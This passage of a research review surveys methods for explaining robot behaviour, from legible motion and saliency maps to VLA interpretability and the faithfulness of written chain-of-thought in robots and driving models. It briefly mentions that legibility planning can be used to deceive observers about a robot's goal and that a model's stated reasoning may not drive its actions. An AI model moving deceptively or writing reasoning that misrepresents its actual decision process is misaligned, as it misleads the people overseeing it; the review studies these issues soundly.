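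The overall scores depend partly on the mix of scenarios. The single language model was competitive on navigation, planning, speech and pizza, but it did much worse on the eight of 20 scenarios about asking people for help, where HEXAR used a causal model. HEXAR's lead in accuracy might be much smaller on a robot that mostly navigates.

The 180 explanations are also weaker evidence than 180 independent ones would be, because the nine in each scenario share the same fault. They come from one robot and one use case, and the researchers designed both the explainers and the faults, so we can't tell from the results how HEXAR would handle an unforeseen problem. Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one, and they disagreed on only about 1%, which makes bias less of a worry. No users took part, so we don't know whether the explanations would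 help them.

In a real home, there may also be no known cause to check an explanation against. The University of York's *How can LLMs read the room* raises this problem for explanations of new plans, because many automatic checks need a reference text.

HEXAR's selector works best when one module is clearly at fault. Suppose the lunch robot's scanner measures a 90 cm doorway as 71 cm. The navigation module stops the robot, and its explainer reports that the gap is too narrow. This explanation accurately describes the navigation module's decision but misses the scanner's error. HEXAR allows explainers to call on each other and the selector to choose several at once, but the tested version always chose one, and its modules had only limited dependencies on each other.

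### When one network replaces the modules

Most of these methods need explicit components or records that an end-to-end network doesn't provide. It has no separate planner to rerun with the nurse's suggestion as a constraint. The network may have learned to keep away from door frames, but it has no 10 cm margin that an engineer can find and change. HEXAR's selector would have no list of failed skills to use.

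LIME still works in principle, since it needs only inputs and outputs. But a camera image has far more inputs than a list of pizza ingredients, and the robot outputs a set of joint speeds instead of one recommendation. LIME could show that the coat affected the robot's speed at one moment, but not whether the robot was avoiding the coat or heading for it.

REFLECT could also explain some failures of an end-to-end robot. In its real-world tests, a person controlled the arm remotely, so the explanations can't have depended on access to the controller's reasoning. If an end-to-end robot dropped a pot, and someone had supplied a list of sub-tasks to check, REFLECT could use the sound and the empty gripper to explain why the water never boiled, but it couldn't explain why the robot's network loosened its grip.

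The same problem exists on a smaller scale in any module that is a neural network, such as an object detector. If the detector labels a coat as a person and the robot fails as a result, an engineer can trace the failure to that label, but would need other methods to find out why the detector made the mistake.

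## Can a robot's movement make its intentions clear?

A robot can give people useful information before they ask for it. If the lunch robot moves to one side of the corridor while the nurse is still a few metres away, she can see where to walk and doesn't have to stop.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two easily confused properties of movement. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early and confidently.

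Suppose a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups that stand close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either cup. If the arm first swings out to the left, its target is clear sooner, but someone who already knew the target would not expect the detour. With only one cup on the table, the straight reach would be both predictable and legible.

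### The mathematics of a clear path

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect robots to move efficiently. Let $C[\xi]$ be the cost of a path $\xi$. The most predictable path from the start $S$ to a goal $G$ is then the cheapest one:

$$\xi^*_{G} = \arg\min_{\xi:\,S \to G} C[\xi]$$

Now suppose the observer has seen only the part of the path from $S$ to the robot's current position $Q$. Let $V_G(X)$ be the lowest cost of getting from a point $X$ to $G$, and let $P(G)$ be how likely the observer considered $G$ at the start. The observer's belief in $G$ is

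$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(G)\,\frac{\exp\bigl(-(C[\xi_{S \to Q}] + V_G(Q))\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(-V_G(S)\bigr)}$$

The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ via the path so far with the cost of going there directly. The more wasteful the path so far is for reaching $G$, the less likely the observer thinks it is that $G$ is the robot's goal.

In an invented example, the two cups are equally likely targets at the start, and the direct path to each has a cost of 1.0. The arm's motion so far has a cost of 0.5, and finishing the reach would add 0.7 for the left cup or 1.1 for the right. The fraction is $e^{-1.2}/e^{-1.0} = 0.82$ for the left cup and $e^{-1.6}/e^{-1.0} = 0.55$ for the right. An observer would therefore give the left cup a probability of $0.82/(0.82+0.55)$, or about 0.60.

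The table compares this path with a straight reach and a wider curve. As in Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the cost function adds up the squared speed over a movement of fixed duration, so a longer path has a higher cost.

| Path to the left cup | Spent by halfway | Still needed for left cup | Still needed for right cup | Belief in left cup | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
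| Curved | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Wide curve | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.65 | 1.7 |

Exaggerating the curve makes the goal clearer but the path longer, and the gains in clarity diminish. The first 0.2 of extra cost raises the belief by 8 percentage points, but the next 0.5 raises it by only 5.

To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the belief in the true goal $G^*$ over the duration $T$ of the movement:

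$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start, so early clarity counts most. Suppose we check the belief at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A path with beliefs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.68, while one with beliefs of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 scores 0.65, although their unweighted averages are equal.

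The planner starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. These adjustments exaggerate the robot's movement, much as animators have long exaggerated movements to make them readable, although nobody programmed the exaggeration in.

### How much exaggeration is too much?

With this cost function, the planner can keep raising the score by swinging the arm further out. Real observers would eventually conclude that the robot was broken or heading somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore require that $C[\xi] \le \beta$, where $\beta$ is a fixed limit. In the cup example, a limit of 1.2 would allow the curved path but not the wide one.

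Making a robot's movement easier to understand makes it less efficient, by an amount that a designer can measure and limit. The loss comes from the path the robot takes, not the type of controller, since a neural network that people can't interpret could follow the same path.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. One group stopped the video as soon as they knew which of two objects the character was reaching for. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. However, the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

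Another group rated how well each movement matched their expectations. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each described something different. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The method depends on knowing what observers consider efficient, and observers may not agree on that.

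In a second experiment, 297 people watched the dot move under seven caps. Legibility rose with the cap up to $\beta = 40$, then levelled off. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident about the goal at $\beta = 320$ than at $\beta = 40$, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object, so raising the cap too far may confuse people.

### Passing someone in a corridor

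A robot also has to signal the right intention. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a robot came towards them. The robot's destination was obvious, but people needed to know which side it would pass on.

The researchers measured how early the person and the robot were on course to pass each other at a comfortable distance, in seconds before their closest point. When the robot's path signalled its destination, they were on course 0.08 seconds before that point, no better than the 0.28 seconds with no signalling. When it signalled a randomly chosen passing side, the figure was 1.22 seconds. The best method, which reinforced whichever side the two were already starting to take, reached 1.63 seconds. People also rated this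 method more competent than the random one, at 5.75 against 5.05 out of 9.

These results are better evidence that encounters went smoothly than that people understood the robot's intentions. A robot that gets out of the way early will do well on this measure even if the person hasn't noticed. The robot did 23% of the avoiding with the best method, compared with 14% with no signalling. People's ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly between methods.

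Another 45 people walked the corridor while answering questions about a recording they were listening to. The best method still gave 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.81 seconds without signalling. However, these distracted walkers did not rate the methods significantly differently. Legible movement may therefore help people who are barely paying attention to the robot, though they may not notice the difference.

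### Spending time to save effort

A legible path can be worthwhile even when it is less efficient. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot predicts which object they want and helps them reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell which one the robot has picked, so they keep steering even when the robot is right.

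At each step, the researchers' system chooses the movement that maximises progress plus $\lambda$ times clarity. Clarity is high if the movement would make sense for someone who wanted the chosen object but not for someone who wanted the most similar alternative. The robot also takes more control when it is confident and close to the object.

In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which of two objects the robot had chosen. With ordinary assistance, people were right in 54% of trials, barely above chance. With medium and high legibility, they were right in 96% and 99%. But some people found high legibility too assertive, and they rated collaboration no better than with medium legibility.

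In a test with a real robot arm, 15 people used a joystick to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick input by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Someone who tires easily would probably accept the extra second, but a warehouse operator might not. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong about the user's goal. Clear movement should expose the mistake sooner, but the user would also have less control to correct it.

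Legible movement can save time overall if it helps others do their part sooner. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people did a physical task with a robot. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), teams of artificial agents also worked more efficiently when their members could act legibly.

Legible movement doesn't always help, though. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it sorted coloured shapes into holes, and step in when they thought it would fail. Legible motion did not significantly improve their judgement of when to step in. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Also, in half of the planned failures, the arm missed the holes altogether, often near the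 right one, and a path designed to show which hole the arm is aiming for may not reveal a near miss.

### Showing what the robot can't do

A robot may also need to show that it cannot do something. If a robot arm grasps a cup that is too heavy to lift and then stops, an observer could equally conclude that it has crashed or is waiting for permission. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, instead made a simulated robot act out an attempt at the task.

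The planner keeps the hand where it got stuck and moves the elbow, shoulder and base in the direction the hand should have gone. When the robot can't lift the heavy cup, its elbow rises while its hand stays still. When a shelf won't move, the whole robot leans towards it. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns more slowly and repeats this twice. Copying the joint angles of a successful lift worked less well because it made the elbow drop.

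The researchers compared these attempts with a robot that repeated the failed action, such as reaching for the cup, three times. Across five tasks and 120 people, 95% of those who saw the attempts ranked the right goal first out of four, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures. The cause of the failure was harder to convey. On average, the attempts moved the right cause from third place to second in a list of five.

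The method also can't show whether the cup is too heavy or the robot is too weak, although the remedies might differ. It doesn't cover problems with grasping or perception either. For example, a robot that hasn't seen the cup has no failed hand movement to act out.

### Lights, gaze and gestures

Robots have other wordless ways to communicate. Wallkötter and colleagues describe robots that use gaze, together with speech, to show a human teacher what confuses them. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the mathematics of legibility can also make pointing gestures clearer. Wallkötter and colleagues expected to find research on explaining with beeps and tones, but found none.

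*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of signal on the same four-legged robot. In the study, 210 people watched short videos and were asked what the robot would do next, such as turn left or let a pedestrian go first. In the body-language videos, the robot made movements such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
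|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body language | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text on the robot | 88% |

The text and speech almost stated the answer, with phrases such as "turning left", and the videos showed an enlarged display. Text and speech might do much worse in a noisy street or from behind the robot. The researchers hadn't optimised the body movements for legibility, so movement could achieve more than 44%. Body language tripled people's accuracy compared with no signal, but made them slightly less confident. Combining signals did not make people more accurate than text or speech alone.

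These results suggest that a robot in a care home should give a short spoken or written message when a misunderstanding could hurt someone. Movement is better suited to routine encounters, where constant announcements would be tiresome.

### What movement leaves out

A robot's movement can only help observers tell apart the goals they have in mind, and sometimes it can't do even that. If there are three cups in a row, the clearest path to the middle one is straight, because a curve to either side would suggest one of the other cups.

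Movement is also a poor way to explain past decisions. A wide turn into the corridor can show the nurse which way the lunch robot is going, but not that it chose this route because the day-room door is locked. A resident who asks what the robot would do if she fell also needs an answer in words or pictures, because the robot can't show her this by the way it drives.

Movement that seems clear can still mislead. Dragan extended the same mathematics to deception, since a planner that can strengthen an observer's belief in the robot's true goal can also strengthen belief in a false one.

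The planner needs an explicit goal, a list of alternatives and a cost function, which an end-to-end network may not provide. A robot controlled by such a network may still move legibly, but if it doesn't, the engineer has no cap to adjust.

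## How can a learned policy that gives no reasons be explained?

Engineers can run experiments on an end-to-end network, even though it has no stored plan or safety margin to cite as a reason. They can change its input or the numbers inside it and record how its output changes. If it learned from rewards, they can also examine the gains and losses it predicts.

### Which parts of the image mattered

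A *saliency map* colours each part of an image by how much the network's output depends on it. Greying out the coat in the doorway was one way to make such a map. If $f(x)$ is the output for image $x$, and $x'_i$ is the same image with part $i$ altered, the saliency of that part is

$$S_i = |f(x) - f(x'_i)|$$

The map answers the question "Which parts of the image affected this decision?" but, as with LIME, it doesn't explain what role they played.

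Saliency maps can expose a policy that relies on the wrong cue. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers added hint pixels to the images of Atari games. The maps could help people without AI training spot programs that relied on the hints and ignored the rest of the game.

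Ordinary maps are harder to read. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people judged whether a map matched a short Pac-Man video. They were right in 56.5% of trials in the first half and 65.5% in the second, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Which gains and losses mattered

Many policies that learn from rewards estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and choose the action with the highest value. *Reward decomposition* splits this value into separate types of reward $c$:

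$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the lunch robot had learned these values for the doorway:

| Expected gain or loss | Stop | Drive in |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering lunch | +2 | +8 |
| Hitting something | 0 | −9 |
| Blocking the corridor | −1 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | −1 |

The robot stops because +1 is more than −1. If the nurse asks why it didn't drive in, the table provides a contrastive explanation: the expected loss from a collision outweighs the gain from delivering lunch. The explanation is also faithful, because the robot chooses its action by adding up these numbers, though the numbers may be wrong.

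Reward decomposition requires designers to choose the types of reward before training, and the policy has to learn a value for each. It is therefore not strictly a post-hoc method, and engineers can't simply add it to a finished robot.

### Which moments reveal the policy

Saliency maps and reward bars explain one decision at a time. A *policy summary* gives a global explanation by showing a person a few revealing moments from a long run. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, picks the moments when the choice of action matters most:

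$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In an empty corridor, the lunch robot's best action might be worth 10 and its worst 9, so the importance is 1. At the top of a staircase, the values might be 8 and −50, so the importance is 58. The algorithm would skip the corridor and show a clip of the staircase. A variant also avoids clips that are too similar.

Huang and colleagues used a similar idea for self-driving cars in 2018. Their *critical states* are situations where the decision matters a lot, such as driving on a highway in heavy traffic rather than on an empty one. According to Anderson and colleagues, people who saw the critical states could place more trust in the agent that had trained for longer, as calibrated trust requires.

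Both methods can miss important moments if they rely on the policy's own estimates to find them. If the robot has wrongly learned that the staircase is harmless, it will estimate similar values for all its actions there, and the summary will leave out the behaviour a care-home manager most needs to see.

### The Oregon State study

Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people in a study funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 of the participants had played at least ten hours of strategy games.

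The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent controls a tank surrounded by four areas. At each turn it has to attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its allies suffer damage. Participants were assigned to one of four treatments:

- *Control:* the game, the score and the agent's moves, with no explanation
- *Saliency:* the same, plus saliency maps
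- *Rewards:* the same as Control, plus bars showing six types of expected gain or loss for each possible attack
- *Everything:* both the maps and the bars

The program made the maps by changing one property of one object at a time, such as turning an enemy into an ally or changing its health by 30%. Most of the altered scenes could plausibly occur in the game, unlike scenes with grey patches.

Participants went through 14 of the agent's decisions. They predicted each attack and gave their reasons before they saw the move and any explanation of it. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

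The Everything group, which saw both saliency maps and reward bars, described the agent significantly better than the Control group (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. The reward bars also helped some people find a flaw. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its own allies at random, so it learned to predict losses from such attacks. It still predicted those losses after training, when the random attacks had stopped. Only eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, ten had seen saliency maps.

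The predictions were much less consistent:

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the Control group were right without any explanation |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The Control group did best and the Everything group did worst |
| 4 and 7 | Most people were wrong, but the two groups with reward bars did better than the others |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than random guessing (25%) |

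At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One Control participant used that rule and predicted the attack correctly. A participant in the Everything group tried to combine the tank's health, the objects' allegiance and a supposed preference for healthy enemies, and got it wrong. Participants had a time limit for each decision. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the study, reports that the Everything group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

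The reward bars may also have distracted people from the game. Participants who saw only the bars often tried to guess which bars would be tallest next, and they mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group.

Anderson and colleagues found that no group clearly did best, since each of the four, including Control, outperformed the others at several decisions. The explanations also had different strengths, and the combination that produced the best descriptions was the most tiring to use. The comparison is imperfect because the Everything group could look at four rows of saliency maps and the Saliency group only one, so the extra maps may have caused some of the overload.

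Even in this small game, the screen showed 24 reward bars, six for each of four possible attacks. A robot arm that can move each joint at any speed has far more than four options, so a designer would have to choose a few to compare.

### Can people understand an agent that has no model?

The agent in the game was *model-free*, meaning it had learned what each attack was worth but couldn't predict how the game would change afterwards. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that people struggle to form a coherent mental model of an AI that has no coherent model itself.

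Their follow-up study used a battle game based on StarCraft II. The new agent had learned to predict the state of the game 30 seconds ahead and chose actions by searching a tree of possible futures. Eleven people saw explanations that included this tree, and another eleven saw explanations of a model-free agent in the same interface. The people who saw the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while the others made 20.

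The result fits the conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because a tree of futures gives people more to talk about, and the number of comments doesn't measure whether they understood the agent correctly.

Dodge and colleagues then gave some people a procedure for using the explanations, in which they predicted what the agent would do, described what it did and worked out why. People who followed it reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations but no procedure. They also found significantly more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. A company that gives its engineers an explanation tool should probably give them a similar procedure too.

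### Background clutter and failure

If a vision-language-action (VLA) model has only learned to imitate human demonstrations, engineers have no reward values to split up or use to summarize its behavior. They can still make saliency maps. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used these maps to investigate whether robots fail more often when they rely on irrelevant parts of the image.

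The researchers studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Their method blurs a random set of image patches, measures how much the predicted action changes, and repeats this 100 times with different sets. Patches whose blurring often coincides with large changes get high scores. The researchers then calculate what share of the highest-scoring patches lies in irrelevant regions, such as the wall, shadows or objects not involved in the task.

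They compared this share with the success rate on 41 simulated tasks, 23 of which were new to the robot. The correlation was −0.77, so the robot tended to fail more on tasks where it relied more on irrelevant regions. This was the strongest correlation from the five cut-offs tried for what counted as a high score. It doesn't prove that the background caused the failures, because an unfamiliar task could cause both failure and more erratic responses to the image.

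The method could still help an engineer decide which tasks need more testing. But one map takes 5.18 seconds to compute, about 66 times as long as the robot takes to choose its actions, so the method is only practical after the robot has acted.

### Opening the network

As a network processes an image and an instruction, each layer passes on long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers have borrowed four tools from the study of language models to work out what these numbers do.

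| Tool | What the engineer does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple model to predict a fact, such as which instruction the robot received, from the activations | Is this information present? |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits the activations into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once | What patterns might the network be using? |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another | Does this part of the network change the action? |
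| Steering | Strengthens, weakens or fixes chosen activations | Can we change the behaviour without retraining? |

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network. It turns a list of activations $h$ into a longer list $z$, sets all but the largest entries to zero and tries to reconstruct $h$ from those that remain:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W h), \qquad \hat{h} = D z$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. If one entry of $z$ is large mainly when the robot is grasping something, a researcher might label it "grasping". The label is a guess until someone shows that changing that entry also changes the robot's grasp.

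In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained over 520 of these autoencoders on five VLAs. Switching off a single feature often made no difference to the robot, probably because the networks spread a concept over several features. An accurate reconstruction can also be useless for control. When they averaged $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations over a batch of planned actions, the autoencoder still captured over 95% of the variation. But when they put the reconstruction back into the model, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

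Grant and colleagues cite earlier work on steering, in which researchers changed a robot's speed and how high it lifted objects by fixing the values of chosen neurons. An engineer could use this to slow down a robot, but it wouldn't explain why the robot was moving fast.

### Does the instruction matter?

A robot that puts the soup in the basket when told to may be following the instruction, or it may be repeating a task it learned to associate with the scene. Grant and colleagues tested this by changing or deleting instructions on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Without an instruction, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly clear, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the same scene allowed several goals. When told *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

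Yet a probe could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy in every VLA tested. The networks contained this information even when it had little effect on the robot's behaviour, so a probe can't show that a robot used the information it detects.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied which words in an instruction matter. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an absent object, and deleting the whole instruction. They then restored the original activations in individual layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, to see how this affected the predicted movement.

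Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but only weakly to rephrasing or to instructions that named an absent object. For GR00T, naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym, which is worrying if a user asks for something that isn't on the table.

Much of the analysis relied on attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping activations without making every swap. When Wulff and Cangelosi compared the estimates with real swaps, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for $\pi_{0.5}$. For reversed directions in $\pi_{0.5}$, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs. Their layer-by-layer results for $\pi_{0.5}$ are therefore much less reliable. They also compared all predictions with the original demonstrations, so they could detect that "right" changed the movement, but not whether the robot would have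 gone right.

### Reaching for where things used to be

VLAs often fail when someone moves an object from its usual place. Grant and colleagues investigated this with activation patching. They recorded a robot's activations during one task, then inserted them while the robot had a different scene and instruction. In 1,968 simulated episodes, $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA, a smaller model, and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. GR00T's rate dropped to 6.7% when the researchers compared the speed and direction of the robot's hand instead of its action commands.

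They repeated the experiment with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm. The arm performed the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 trials in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. Random activations of the same size almost never had this effect. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, even if there was nothing there to grasp.

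Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates, not a general idea such as "pick up the cup". This is convincing for the activations they replaced, but those came from the last two of the 18 layers that generate $\pi_{0.5}$'s actions. We would expect activations so close to the output to describe a specific movement. The arm went to the moved object when no activations were inserted, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot normally ignores where things are.

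*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the unaltered behaviour of six vision-language-action models in simulation. When the requested object and another object swapped positions, five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

To find out why, the researchers left the scene as it was and asked for a different object. Three models still went to the location for the scene's original task, whatever the instruction, which the researchers call a *scene shortcut*. The other three, including $\pi_{0.5}$, usually went to where the newly requested object had been during training. This is an *instruction shortcut*, in which the object's name triggers a movement to a familiar place.

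In $\pi_{0.5}$, however, the part of the network that processes the object's name also responded to the object's new position in the image. The researchers therefore blocked two routes from the instruction to the action, one at a time. One goes through the image and helps locate the named object, and the other goes directly from the words to the action.

| | Reached the moved object | Reached the object in its usual place |
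|---|---|---|
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 | 199 of 200 |
| Image route blocked | 0 of 200 | not reported |
| Neither blocked | 29 of 200 | not reported |

The 29 is lower than the earlier 42 because this test excluded reaches that a shortcut could also explain. The results suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ uses the image to find the object, but that the direct route often overrides it. During training, the object was always in its usual place, so both routes led to the same movement and training did not favor either one.

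The researchers turned this diagnosis into a repair. If $v$ is the movement the network predicts, $v_g$ the contribution of the image route and $v_d$ the contribution of the direct route, the robot instead uses

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

This repair raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% in one set of tasks without retraining, while success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Its success is better evidence for the diagnosis than a plausible heat map would be. But the repair didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the network barely linked the name to the right part of the image and so there was little to strengthen.

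How far an object has moved also matters. In another test, the unmodified $\pi_{0.5}$ reached every object moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those moved more than 30 cm. This may be why Grant and colleagues' real arm could find objects 10 to 15 cm from their usual place.

### Who can use these results?

These methods are mainly useful to engineers who have access to the network itself and time to run tests. If a robot keeps reaching for an empty spot, blocking each route can help them choose a fix, since different faults can look the same to someone watching. A robot that has located the object but follows a shortcut may need only a correction like the one above, while a robot that can't link the name to the object probably needs new training data.

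An accident investigator could use some of the same tools, but would need the exact version of the network and the images it received. $\pi_{0.5}$ also starts each batch of actions from random numbers, so the investigator would need those too. A recorder that saves one camera frame every ten seconds wouldn't be enough.

Most of this work is still to be done for the nurse. Suppose she moves a cup to the other end of a table and a robot arm reaches for where the cup used to be. A useful explanation would be, "I went to where the cup usually is. Please move it back or point to it." To say this truthfully, the robot would have to establish that a shortcut caused this particular reach. The studies mostly report rates over hundreds of episodes. Someone would then have to test whether the explanation helps her.

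## Does a robot's written reasoning reflect what drives its actions?

Some VLAs already produce sentences like the one the nurse needs. Before they act, they write down what they see and what they are about to do, and a robot or car could show people this text. The action may not depend on the text, even though it reads like an account of the robot's reasons, because the model still has the camera images when it chooses an action.

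### Writing before acting

The idea comes from language models, which often solve hard problems more accurately if they first write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted it to robot arms. A list of sub-tasks wasn't enough for a robot, which also has to work out where things are. They therefore trained OpenVLA to write the following before each action:

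1. the task in other words
2. a plan
3. the current sub-task
4. the next movement, such as "move left"
5. the position of the gripper in the image
6. the names and positions of the objects

The training data covered more than 2.5 million recorded moments, far too many for people to annotate, so software wrote the reasoning. An object detector located the objects, and a program translated the arm's recorded movements into stock phrases. Google's Gemini model then received the instruction, a description of the scene and the movements, and wrote a plan with a short explanation of each step. These explanations were guesses about why a human operator had moved the arm, and Gemini made them with the arm's next movements already in its input. OpenVLA learned to write the same kind of text.

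Training with the reasoning raised the robot's success rate by 28 percentage points over an OpenVLA trained on the same robot data without it. Each system was tested in 314 real-world trials, some with unfamiliar objects and instructions. People could also correct the robot by editing its text, which can only work if its actions depend at least partly on that text.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model of the same name that writes a *chain of causation*, a short text linking one driving decision to the evidence for it. Earlier driving datasets contained vague advice to be cautious and irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some cited events that happened after the decision, because the annotators had seen the whole video. NVIDIA combined automatic labelling with human work to produce more specific explanations. The model writes its text first, and a decoder then generates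 a path of 64 points covering about six seconds.

After the model learned from these examples, NVIDIA trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding good reasoning, as judged by another large model, and agreement between the text and the path. The reasoning scores rose by 45% and agreement by 37%. Compared with a version that only predicts paths, the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

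*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to roadworks, where cones and barriers override the lane markings. Training the model to write causal reasoning reduced the error in its predicted path by 9.0%. Reinforcement learning reduced the error by another 3.0%, although it rewarded only agreement between the path and the stated manoeuvre, such as "steer left".

Rewarding a model when its written reasoning agrees with its path can improve driving, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning guides the car. The model can earn the reward by changing its path to fit the text or by changing the text to fit a path it would have chosen anyway.

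### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves the action. A model could drive better after learning to write explanations, even if those explanations don't affect the path it chooses. A car's reasoning could also be faithful but harmful, for example if it wrote that the next lane was clear when it wasn't, and changed lanes because of that sentence.

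Let $o$ be what the model observes, $z$ the text it writes and $a$ its action. The model's policy is

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The last term contains both $z$ and $o$, so the model can base its action on the images and bypass the text. Under the strictest kind of faithfulness, the observation would affect the action only through the text. That standard is hard to meet with a sentence like "yield to the cyclist", which doesn't specify 64 points on a path.

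Foutter and colleagues first checked whether better driving went with better reasoning, and found a weak and inconclusive link. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes, and an annotator judged whether each model's written reasoning fitted the scene. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the later model's text was better, but it also improved when neither text fitted the scene and when the earlier model's text was better.

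They then trained a separate driving model to write a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre before its path. A faithful model should pass five checks:

- The description fits the images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the manoeuvre.
- The path also fits the justification.

Reasoning that drives a model's actions must pass all five checks, but passing them doesn't prove that the reasoning drives the actions, because a model could choose its path from the images and still write a consistent story. To make the checks usable in training, the researchers built a critic called Pinocchio. They trained it on verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against Gemini's verdicts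 was 87%.

The table shows how models trained with different rewards performed on about 20,000 German driving scenes. All the models started from the same version and trained on American scenes.

| Reward in reinforcement learning | Path error (starting model = 100%) | Passed all five checks | Path fits the justification |
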